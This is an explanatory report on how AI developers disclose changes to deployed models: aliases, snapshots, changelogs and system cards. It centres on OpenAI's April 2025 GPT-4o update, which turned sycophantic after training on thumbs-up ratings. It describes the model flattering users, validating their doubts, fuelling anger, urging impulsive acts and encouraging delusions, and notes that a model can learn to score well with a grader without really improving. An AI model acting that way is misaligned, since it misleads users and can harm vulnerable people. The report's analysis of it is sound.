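# How AI developers disclose changes to models already in use

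## What can change after launch, and where companies report it

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. People use these models through an app or website, or they pay to send requests from their own software through an API (application programming interface). Either way, the model runs on computers that the developer, or a cloud company working with it, controls. The developer can therefore change the model at any time without users having to install anything, and they may not notice the change.

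After launch, developers often retrain models, rewrite the instructions that accompany them, adjust safety checks, move users from one model to another and withdraw old versions. When they tell the public about these changes, they use various documents that developed separately for different readers.

### The parts of a chatbot

A product like ChatGPT is made up of several pieces of software. The central one is the model, which uses billions of numbers called weights, set during training, to calculate which words are likely to come next. Developers first train a base model on text. They then train it further, in a stage called post-training, to shape its behaviour, including its tone, what it refuses and how closely it follows instructions.

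Developers can also change the parts of a product that surround the model's weights. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the provider places before the user's messages. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's system prompt supplies current information, such as the names of the company's latest models, and encourages habits such as discussing topics factually. Safety classifiers are separate programs that scan messages and replies for forbidden content. Tools let the model search the web or read files. A router is software that selects which model answers a given message.

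ChatGPT had most of these parts when GPT-5 launched in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chose between them. OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as users switching models manually. Once a user reached a usage limit, a smaller "mini" model handled further questions. A switch to a different model that is triggered by a limit or a safety rule is called a fallback.

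Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort the changes that developers make after launch into three layers.

Model-layer changes alter the model's weights. They can come from post-training, distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) or quantization (storing the weights at lower numerical precision to reduce computation). The Chinese developer DeepSeek made such a change on 31 July 2026, when it updated the model that developers call as deepseek-v4-flash without changing the name. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log*, the new version had the same architecture and size as the old one and differed only in its post-training.

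System-layer changes alter the system prompt, classifiers, tools, routing or amount of computing allowed for each answer, without changing the model's weights. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises that the weights behind a given model identifier stay fixed, but adds that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic (the code that picks each next word from the model's candidates) can change, occasionally with small effects on behaviour. It advises developers who notice a previously stable model acting differently to suspect this kind of update first.

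Surface-layer changes concern where someone uses the model, such as an app or an API. Anthropic periodically updates the system prompt in its apps, but those updates do not apply to the API, so someone testing Claude through the API is examining something slightly different from what app users have. Editing a prompt is a system-layer change, but it also creates a surface difference here because the edit applies only to the apps. DeepSeek's July update also involved two layers, because the new weights went to the API while the company's app and website kept the old ones. Abraham and Bucknall also count replacing the model partway through a session as a surface-layer change, which includes ChatGPT's switch to a mini model.

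The division is useful mainly because rules and safety reports tend to concern the model layer, as Abraham and Bucknall point out, while many changes happen in the other two layers.

### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, usually with its own dated or numbered identifier. Developers can lock in a snapshot so that "performance and behavior remain consistent" (OpenAI, *Chat Latest*). An alias is a stable model name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot.

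Two entries in OpenAI's *Changelog* show how the model behind an alias can change. On 15 December 2025, OpenAI released a new snapshot of a small voice model, gpt-realtime-mini-2025-12-15. The alias gpt-realtime-mini stayed on the October snapshot until 13 January 2026, when OpenAI moved it to the December one. Software that used the alias switched models that day without any change to its code, but software that specified gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06 was unaffected. OpenAI gave both dated names in the announcement, so developers who preferred the old version knew which name to use.

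Developers cannot tell from a model's name alone whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Among Anthropic's models, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that version, whereas claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot. Anthropic calls it "a common misconception" that names like claude-sonnet-4-6 move to newer versions. Some aliases have no fixed snapshot that developers can request. OpenAI lists no dated snapshot for chat-latest, the API name for the model currently in ChatGPT, and recommends other models for finished products. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *All models* similarly recommended aliases for experimenting and specific versions for production.

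DeepSeek has the longest public record of a moving alias. Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases in nineteen months under the same identifier, deepseek-chat. The table below lists each release and the changes DeepSeek reported in its log.

| Date | Model behind deepseek-chat | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 | Better instruction-following (63.9% to 77.6% on the IFEval test) |
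| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 | Better reasoning, coding and role-play |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 | Chat model and coding model merged into one |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 | Better mathematics (74.8% to 82.8% on MATH-500) and coding |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | New model; no test results in the entry |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | Better reasoning, web design and Chinese writing |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | One model with "thinking" and "non-thinking" modes |
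| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | Less mixing of Chinese and English; fewer stray characters |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | Version name and a link |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | Version name and a link |

A program set up in late May 2024 to use deepseek-chat, and never edited since, would have run on ten successive versions. Some were small repairs and others were new models. Two of them came only a week apart.

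In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed deepseek-chat at its V4-Flash model and scheduled the name to stop working on 24 July. In September it introduced a new alias, deepseek-flash, which it moved to a newer snapshot on 17 October. Even deepseek-v4-flash, which appears to name a specific version, led to V4.1 Flash from September, because DeepSeek had retired the older model and redirected its name for compatibility.

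DeepSeek gave a named version and date for each of the ten releases, so none was what Abraham and Bucknall call a silent update, a change that affects users' experience and that the provider does not publicly tie to a named version and date. However, the ten entries give no instructions for staying on the previous version. They also include no safety results, so readers learn little about how DeepSeek checked each update.

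### Testing an update and taking it back

Developers check updates in two main ways before everyone receives them. In an offline evaluation, the developer runs the new version on fixed sets of prompts before any user sees it, scores the answers, and compares them with the old version's. This can only find faults that someone thought to write a test for. In an A/B test, the developer gives some users the new version and compares their reactions, such as thumbs up or down, with those of users on the old one. These reactions show what users like, which may differ from what is good for them.

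If an update still goes wrong, the developer can withdraw it and return to the earlier version, which is called a rollback. OpenAI announced one in April 2025 in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, after an update had made the model sycophantic, meaning prone to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of truth or their interests. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on sycophancy* that both kinds of test had looked favourable.

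### The documents

Seven kinds of document carry most of the news about changes. The developer writes all seven itself, about its own product.

| Document | Main readers | When it appears | What it normally contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release notes | People who use the app | Around the time of a launch or product change | Dated entries on new models, features and changes in behaviour |
| API changelog | Developers building on the API | Usually on the day of the change | New model names, alias moves, prices, bug fixes |
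| System card (some companies say "model card") | Researchers, regulators, journalists | With a major model launch | Capabilities, safety tests and safeguards |
| Addendum | Readers of the original card | With a later update or variant | Test results for the new version, as a supplement to the card |
| Card correction | Readers of the original card | After someone finds an error | The corrected figure or passage, sometimes with a dated list of edits |
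| Retirement notice | Developers, and users attached to a model | Ahead of the shutdown | Date of notice, date of shutdown, suggested replacement |
| Postmortem | Users, developers, the press | After a failure | What went wrong, why the company missed it, what will change |

Reporting is less orderly in practice than in the table. A company may keep separate records of the same type for different products. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* cover the API and its developer tools, while the Claude apps and Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, each have their own. A company may also correct a mistake in a different document from the one that contained it. Abraham and Bucknall note that xAI used the model card for Grok 4.1 to correct an error in its earlier reporting. Someone who had saved only the earlier document would not have learned of the correction.

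Deprecation is the announcement that a model will be withdrawn, and retirement is the date it stops being available. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company told developers on 2 June 2026 that three image models would shut down on 1 December, and named gpt-image-2 as the replacement. A retirement date applies only to the company that sets it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, which also sells access to Claude, listed the model until 10 September, 143 days later by Abraham and Bucknall's count.

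### Who needs to know

Ordinary users have the least control. An app may let them choose a model, but normally not a snapshot, and users who have not seen a release note can mistake a change in the model's tone or advice for chance variation. Published system prompts help a little, but for its current models Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions.

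Even an improvement to a model creates work for developers who use it through the API, because their software usually depends on details of the model's behaviour, such as the format of its answers, how it interprets certain kinds of images and which requests it refuses. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images. It recommended that developers who use images rerun their evaluations. Those who had tuned a product around the bug had to check whether the tuning still made sense.

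The wording of a notice matters to developers too. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer running gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 in a live product asked whether the shutdown due on 10 December 2026 would end only that snapshot or the alias gpt-5-mini as well. The customer could switch to the alias if it remained available, but would need a new model if the whole family was being shut down.

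Researchers have a stricter requirement, because an experiment that nobody can repeat is weak evidence. Many APIs offer settings that reduce randomness. A "temperature" of zero makes the model favour its most likely next word, and a fixed "seed" makes the random choices repeatable. Abraham and Bucknall distinguish this from what they call reproducible replay, because the settings make one snapshot's output more consistent but don't guarantee that the same snapshot will be available next month. In another forum post, *Feature Request*, the writer asked OpenAI for a dated snapshot of the fast GPT-5 model, so that its behaviour would not change after results were published. The request did not include disclosing the model's contents.

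A regulator reading a system card needs to know that the card describes the model the public is using. Abraham and Bucknall borrow the legal phrase "chain of custody" for that link. In GPT-5's system card, OpenAI reported safety results for gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking, while its API offered a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card did not specify which dated snapshot had produced the results, so an auditor querying the API could not match the two. Naming the snapshot would have solved only part of the problem, because the identifier an API returns is the company's own statement, and outsiders have no public means of checking that the weights, system prompt and classifiers in service are the ones the company tested.

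## The April 2025 GPT-4o update and OpenAI's two accounts of it

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI published a short explanation, and three days later a second one in which it described how it trains an update, which checks it runs and how it decided to launch this update.

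### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI wrote in its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints started at once. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that users complained of absurd flattery, and that when one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also affected people more seriously, by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

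OpenAI staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend and had concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI published its first explanation on Tuesday 29 April. According to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*, all users were back on an older version by late that day. OpenAI published its second explanation on Friday 2 May.

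The prompt change was a stopgap. OpenAI later said in the GPT-5 system card that system prompts are easy to modify but affect a model's answers less than post-training does.

### The release note of 25 April

On the day the update reached all users, its entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* was three sentences long. The table compares that entry with OpenAI's account of 2 May.

| Subject | Release note, 25 April | Explanation, 2 May |
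|---|---|---|
| Memory | Better timing in saving memories | Better use of memory, which in some cases made sycophancy worse |
| Knowledge and skills | Better problem-solving in science and mathematics | Fresher data |
| Manner | "Subtle changes" that made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations | A noticeable increase in sycophancy |
| Use of ratings in training | No mention | A new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings |
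| Doubts before launch | No mention | Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |

Nothing in the later account shows that the note was false, but readers could not have learned from the note that OpenAI had changed what the training rewarded. In the note, OpenAI presented the model's new proactivity as an improvement. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the version had felt off and was too eager to keep conversations going. That eagerness may well be the same trait that OpenAI called proactivity.

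OpenAI admitted on 2 May that its release notes had contained too little information. It said it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had posted about the update on X on the Friday of the rollout, claiming it had improved the model's intelligence and personality.

In a release notes entry dated 29 April, OpenAI also reported that it had reverted the update because of overly agreeable responses. The entry links to both explanations. The second was not published until 2 May, so OpenAI must have edited the entry after 29 April without marking the edit.

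### What OpenAI said had gone wrong

In its first explanation, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. It promised to change its training and system prompts and to let more users test models before release. OpenAI did not mention the new reward signal or the testers' doubts in this explanation. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) recalled that he had criticised it as "relatively thin". He compared the second account to a good postmortem of a service outage in his blog post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which has the same title as OpenAI's second account.

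In its second account, OpenAI describes the training in enough detail to show how ratings could produce flattery. In post-training, OpenAI first fine-tunes the base model on good answers written by people or by other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect factors such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI sets the weight of each signal.

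An example with invented numbers shows why the weights matter. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward signal and 0.4 on predicted user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval carries 10% of the weight, the honest answer has the higher combined score, 0.76 to 0.63. If approval carries 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

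The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an "early assessment" and wrote only that each change may have contributed. In a later, blunter account in the New York Times, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the teams that examined the update found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

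The two OpenAI posts are also hard to reconcile on one point. On 29 April OpenAI described learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as part of how it normally shapes its models, but on 2 May it said this update added a signal based on those ratings. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way, but it did not explain the difference. Willison was surprised that OpenAI appeared to be using the ratings like this for the first time, after collecting them for a couple of years.

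### The review stages

OpenAI's second account lists the checks that a candidate model went through in spring 2025.

OpenAI's offline evaluations tested mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results for this update "generally looked good", including those on behaviour. But none of the tests used to approve launches tracked sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, discouraged it. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the launch process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. They also report that OpenAI built many candidates for the April update and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. A poor offline score could therefore eliminate a candidate,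 but OpenAI named no score that would have stopped the launch altogether.

Expert testers with experience in designing model behaviour talked to each new model before launch. OpenAI called these sessions "vibe checks" and meant them to catch problems that automated tests and A/B tests could miss. For the April 2025 update, some testers reported that the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style. OpenAI considered these doubts when deciding whether to launch, but they could not block the launch by themselves.

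OpenAI said that a model had to pass its safety evaluations before release. These concentrated on harm that a malicious user might try to do with the model's help, and tests of that kind are poorly suited to detecting flattery of well-meaning users. The evaluations also covered answers to questions about suicide and health. Tests for hallucination (invented facts) and deception mostly tracked progress over time and did not directly block launches. OpenAI gave no safety evaluation results for the April update, which presumably passed.

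**Frontier-risk checks and red teaming.** OpenAI also checked whether models that might be among the most capable in existence could help with severe harms such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. It red-teamed those models and risky new products, meaning that people deliberately tried to make them misbehave. OpenAI did not say whether the April update went through either check. It said that red teaming and high-level safety checks had always mattered in final decisions, so a bad result could probably have stopped a launch.

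In small A/B tests, OpenAI looked at users' ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and their patterns of use. The users seemed to like the new version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI tested several candidates on users, and that the best performer was a version staff came to call HH. Four employees told them that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. A poor result could have ruled out a candidate, and HH's good result became the main argument for launching it.

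OpenAI and the New York Times give different orders for these checks. OpenAI listed expert testing before the A/B test, while the Times placed the vibe check on HH after it. If the Times is right, the testers were objecting to a version that had already won the A/B test. If they had objected before the test, OpenAI could have designed it to look for what bothered them.

### Why good metrics outweighed the testers

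OpenAI said it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of positive signals from users who had tried the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

The evidence in favour was weaker than it looked. The offline tests contained nothing specific to sycophancy, so good results on them did not count against the testers' concern. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs ratings, and OpenAI had just begun to reward the model for earning such ratings, so the model would probably do well on them. Training and testing may have overlapped more than OpenAI described. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, the company also trained updates to GPT-4o on millions of head-to-head comparisons by users, and users' choices between pairs of answers were another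 of its A/B measures.

Only the testers judged the update independently of users' approval. OpenAI later wrote that they had been "picking up on a blind spot" in its other measurements.

Commercial aims, like the ratings, favored HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. HH did well on this measure. OpenAI's account mentions "usage patterns" among the A/B measures but not return rates. A company spokesperson told the newspaper that OpenAI pays attention to whether users come back because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. The return rate therefore served as a measure of both usefulness and growth, so outsiders cannot tell from it which of the two decided the launch.

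### An illustration of what an A/B test can miss

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose that 0.1% of conversations with the old model contain a seriously harmful answer, such as encouragement of a delusion, and that an update doubles the rate to 0.2%. A standard formula gives the number of conversations, n, that the test needs in each arm (the group on the old version and the group on the new one):

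n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the old rate, 0.001, and p₂ is the new one, 0.002. The value 1.96 sets a 5% significance level, the risk of a false alarm if both versions have the same rate. The value 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real doubling, at 80%. The company would need about 23,500 conversations per arm, and would expect about 24 harmful ones on the old version and 47 on the new one. With 1,000 conversations per arm, it would expect one and two, a difference that chance could easily produce.

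A company with hundreds of millions of users can easily collect 23,500 conversations, but a person or program must also read them and label the harmful ones. Thumbs ratings do not identify harmful conversations. If users rate 2% of conversations, about one of the 47 harmful ones will have a rating, and that rating may be a thumbs-up if the user enjoyed the encouragement. By the same formula, about 9,800 rated answers per arm are enough to detect a rise in approval from 50% to 52%. The company could therefore have convincing evidence that people liked the new version without detecting a doubling in serious harm.

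Users noticed the ordinary flattery within a day or two, so rarity does not explain why OpenAI missed it. A much smaller test would probably have been enough to catch it if someone had labelled the answers for sycophancy. The dangerous cases are more likely to be rare. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after GPT-5 came out, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. Those figures count people in distress, whatever the model had told them, so they indicate only the rough scale of the problem.

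Researchers also knew before April 2025 that training models on people's approval can reward flattery. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a 2023 Anthropic study of preference models, which developers train to predict which answers people will prefer. In the study, these models often favoured convincingly written sycophantic answers over more accurate ones that contradicted the user.

### What OpenAI left out and what emerged later

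Neither post gives test scores for the withdrawn version or the one before it. OpenAI omitted the A/B test's size and length, the margin by which users preferred the new version, and the thresholds a model had to meet. It did not disclose how heavily it weighted the new reward signal, so other developers cannot judge how much user feedback is too much. It also did not say how many testers had objected or which named version it had restored.

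Later reporting filled some of these gaps and contradicted OpenAI on one point. OpenAI wrote that its internal testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team that ran the vibe check, had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the launch. OpenAI's statement might be literally true if it refers only to formal findings from the hands-on sessions, but it gives the impression that nobody had identified the problem, which is hard to reconcile with the employees' account. The newspaper did not name the employees, and OpenAI has the internal messages that could confirm or refute what they said.

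The reporting also makes the rollback look less complete. OpenAI told users that they were back on a version with "more balanced" behaviour. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as a late March update that staff called GG. The dates match a 27 March entry in the release notes, where OpenAI claimed gains in science, mathematics and coding. According to the newspaper, OpenAI did not want to lose those gains by going back further. But Altman had written on X, in a post quoted by Engadget, that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model too sycophantic, and those updates would include GG. OpenAI later disclosed in the GPT-5 system card that it had adjusted the system prompt of the model that stayed in service. Users had therefore returned to a version that was less sycophantic but still had a milder form of the fault.

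Court cases and official inquiries may produce more evidence. The Japanese incident log 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう (roughly, "let's remember who did what"), citing the Associated Press, records seven lawsuits filed in California on 6 November 2025 on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was excessively sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings. The allegation is about the release of GPT-4o, so it is not direct evidence about the April update, and no court had tested it when the suits began. The Decoder reports that a California judge decided in February 2026 to consolidate 13 lawsuits against the company. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same month.

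A coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June 2026. They demanded records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Such records could show how OpenAI weighed return rates against the testers' concerns, but the subpoena only requires the company to give them to investigators, and the public may never see them.

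### The promises of 2 May

OpenAI committed itself to several changes in its second account:

- to approve the behaviour of each model before launch, and to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good;
- to add sycophancy tests to its launch process;
- to offer an optional "alpha" phase in some cases, in which interested users would try a model and comment before its release;
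- to give more weight to spot checks and interactive testing;
- to improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests;
- to measure better how closely models follow the Model Spec;
- to announce updates proactively, even subtle ones, and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI also wrote that personal advice would become a more meaningful part of its safety work because many more people were using ChatGPT for such advice than a year earlier.

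Most of these changes concern internal procedure, so outsiders cannot tell whether an objection from testers now stops a launch unless OpenAI reports a case in which it did. They can check whether OpenAI publishes a sycophancy score or explains an update's limitations, which its later release notes do for some updates but not for most.

### Sycophancy scores since then

OpenAI published sycophancy scores in the GPT-5 system card in August 2025. For the offline test, it used messages that resembled real traffic and might draw out a bad response. GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast model gpt-5-main scored 0.052, and the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking scored 0.040, where lower is better. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of answers from an early A/B test. The rate for gpt-5-main was 69% lower than GPT-4o's among free users and 75% lower among paying users.

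This was real progress on the weakness of April, since OpenAI was now labelling the behaviour in an A/B test as well as counting users' reactions. But OpenAI did not explain what a score of 0.145 means in practice or how many messages it used, and it gave the A/B results only as relative falls, without the underlying rates. The comparison used the most recent version of GPT-4o at the time, so the score does not show how sycophantic the withdrawn update had been. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5, but did not say whether the same grader produced the published results. If it did, the tests could overstate the improvement, because a model can learn to score well with a particular grader without improving as much on behaviour that the grader does not detect.

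Attention then shifted to users in distress, and in October 2025 OpenAI published an addendum to the GPT-5 card with baseline tests of mental health and emotional reliance. The addendum compared the default model of 15 August with the update of 3 October. Mental health and emotional reliance overlap with sycophancy but are narrower subjects, because a model can avoid encouraging dependence and still praise a bad business plan.

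When OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default models again in August 2026, its card for the launch, *GPT-5.6* (2026), had no section on sycophancy. It instead reported results from simulated conversations in which a difficult user responds to what the model says. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.6 Sol gave acceptable answers 96.1% of the time, compared with 98.9% for the previous default model. On self-harm, the score fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, a drop OpenAI described as statistically significant. These tests are deliberately hard, so the failure rates do not represent ordinary use.

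OpenAI launched the model anyway. It reported that its online tests had shown no increase in undesirable responses on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance, and promised to keep monitoring and to investigate the disagreement. As in April 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to a good result with users than to a warning from another source. This time, though, it published the warning at launch and had checked for the harmful behaviour in its online tests, which it had not done for sycophancy in April. But its statement about those tests gave no sample size. If the behaviour is rare in ordinary use, finding no increase is reassuring only if the tests were large enough to detect one.

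The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers OpenAI's next flagship, opens with seven points about the launch that OpenAI considered most important for safety. Sycophancy is not among them. The chapter on model safety reports results on emotional reliance for users under 18, but no sycophancy score.

Outside researchers have measured sycophancy in newer OpenAI models. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) placed GPT-5.4 around the middle of ten models from several companies and found more sycophancy in personal conflicts than in conflicts at work. In *FIGS* (2026), a test of eight models, GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4% of 390 scenarios designed to reveal sycophancy. Neither set of results can be compared with OpenAI's 2025 scores, because the prompts and grading differ.

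The *FIGS* results also bear on OpenAI's emergency fix of 27 April. When the researchers used a system prompt that told GPT-6 Astra to prioritise accuracy, its failure rate fell to 3.1%. However, its failure rate rose from 0.9% to 15.5% in a separate set of scenarios where the user deserved some validation. A prompt can thus suppress flattery quickly but make the model too grudging with people who are right. The researchers also found that 94% of the sycophantic failures they cited came after the model's first reply, so a test of single answers would miss most of them. OpenAI's August 2026 card includes long simulated conversations that could catch such failures, but OpenAI scored them only for self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance.

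## Release notes and API changelogs

On 2 May 2025 OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and to explain their known limitations. It publishes dated lists of changes, so anyone can check how well it has kept that promise. For ChatGPT users, the *Model Release Notes* cover models, while OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) cover the whole product, including changes as minor as a new payment method in Vietnam. Developers have the API changelog.

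### The same update in two documents

On 16 March 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-5.3 Instant, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI told users in the release note that the update "improves follow-up tone and reduces teaser-style phrasing in responses", and gave examples such as "You'll never believe…". It told developers in the API changelog for the same day that the alias gpt-5.3-chat-latest now pointed to the latest model in ChatGPT.

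A release note describes how a product has changed for its users. An API changelog records what developers get when their software requests a particular model or function. In this case a developer needed both, because the changelog did not indicate a change in tone and the release note did not mention the alias. Neither gave a dated identifier for the old or new version, so a developer who preferred the old version had no name to request it by.

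OpenAI's API changelog can be exact. Each entry has a date, a label such as "Feature", "Update" or "Fix", and usually the names of the affected models. Some entries name both the old snapshot and the new one, as with gpt-realtime-mini. On 3 February 2026, OpenAI reported that improvements to its serving software had made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster in the API, and that the model's weights had not changed.

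OpenAI's entries for the chat-latest alias are much vaguer. OpenAI introduced the alias on 5 May 2026 and updated it on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. The five entries are nearly identical, and OpenAI did not explain in any of them how the model had changed. In May and June it described chat-latest as the newest "Instant" model in ChatGPT, but in August it described it as the newest model for Plus and Pro subscribers. The ChatGPT release notes for 6 August suggest that this was an updated GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the entries were so similar, a developer could easily have missed that the alias had moved to a different line of models.

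OpenAI now also announces ChatGPT and API changes together. Its *रिलीज़ नोट्स* (2026), the Hindi edition of its release notes page, has a single dated list for ChatGPT, the API and the programming assistant Codex. The entry for GPT-6.1 Terra gives the model's availability in ChatGPT and its API name, so readers don't have to match two documents by date.

### Updates in the Model Release Notes since May 2025

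The table covers every update to a model already in ChatGPT that OpenAI listed in its Model Release Notes from 2 May 2025 to 22 August 2026. It leaves out model launches and retirements, and revisions to the Model Spec.

| Date | What changed | Reason given | Evaluation evidence | Known limitations | Safety document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May 2025 | GPT-4o's system prompt | To make the model use the image tool when a user wants an image | None | None | None |
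| 6 June 2025 | Rollback of an o4-mini snapshot | A rise in content flags | Automated monitoring; no figure | None | None |
| 7 June 2025 | Advanced Voice for paying users: intonation and translation | More natural speech | Observations from testing; no figure | Occasional drops in audio quality; stray sounds | None |
| 3 October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant's answers to people in distress | Better recognition and support | Claim that it matched GPT-5 Thinking; no figure | None | None; mentions a blog post |
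| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant's personality, through the system prompt | Smoother, more natural exchanges | None | None | None |
| 4 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Thinking's thinking time | Users preferred faster answers; correction of a mistake | User preference and unspecified testing; no figure | None | None |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant's tone, and its answers to requests for advice | Better style and quality | None | None | None |
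| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant's follow-up tone; fewer teasers | None beyond the change itself | None | None | None |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant's style; fewer long or bulleted answers; removal of the canvas editor | Better style and quality | None | None | None |

OpenAI explained known limitations for one of the nine updates. It gave no test figures for any of the nine and did not refer readers to a system card or addendum. For the three Instant updates from February to May 2026, it described tone and presentation and cited no testing. The count excludes a tenth entry, "GPT-5.3 Instant Update", dated 3 March 2026, because it introduced a new model to replace GPT-5.2 Instant. Including it would make the result one in ten.

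In its voice entry of 7 June 2025, OpenAI warned users about known faults, as it could have done in the other entries. It said the update might cause unexpected variations in tone and pitch, more noticeably with certain voices, and rare "hallucinations" in which users might hear something like an advertisement, gibberish or background music. A user who heard what sounded like an advertisement could learn from the entry that this was a known fault. OpenAI did not say how rare the hallucinations were.

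OpenAI published test results for its October 2025 update in an addendum the same month. In August 2026 the update's release note still did not mention the addendum, although OpenAI had gone back and added a link to its April 2025 entry.

OpenAI was better at referring readers to safety information when it launched models under new names. When it brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May 2025, it referred them to its Safety Evaluations Hub, a page of test results. When it released o3-pro that June, it referred them to the o3 system card.

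### Gaps between the two lists

The Model Release Notes are also incomplete. They have no launch entry for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5 Instant, each of which became ChatGPT's default. GPT-5.2 first appears there on 22 January 2026, six weeks after launch, when OpenAI changed the model's personality. The ChatGPT release notes include all three launches, as well as three updates to text models that are missing from the Model Release Notes.

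In one of these, dated 15 August 2025, OpenAI announced that it had made GPT-5 warmer because users had found it too reserved. It said that the internal evaluations described in the system card showed no increase in sycophancy. Of OpenAI's updates to text models in this period, this one came closest to the spirit of its promise. OpenAI identified the obvious risk, tested for it and told users where to read about the test, but left out the scores. It also defined sycophancy as excessive flattery that can feel insincere, which does not clearly cover a model politely agreeing with a false belief.

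The update of 24 June 2026 raised a similar risk. OpenAI wrote that when users push back on an answer, GPT-5.5 Instant should adapt more effectively instead of repeating its original approach. This is an improvement if the user is right, but giving way to a user who is wrong is sycophancy. OpenAI reported no test or other evidence that would distinguish the two.

In a release note on 6 August 2026, OpenAI told users that an updated GPT-5.6 Sol was more factually reliable and gave more focused answers. It did not tell them that the model had done worse than its predecessor on a self-harm test. OpenAI had disclosed that result in the system card, a much longer document that the release note did not mention.

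These three updates and the nine in the table make twelve, and still only one came with an explanation of known limitations. OpenAI did use a heading for limitations three times in one week: for the voice update on 7 June 2025, the launch of o3-pro on 10 June and an upgrade to ChatGPT's search on 13 June. It has not used one in either list since, so it seems to have dropped the practice soon after adopting it.

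### Why behaviour is hard to describe

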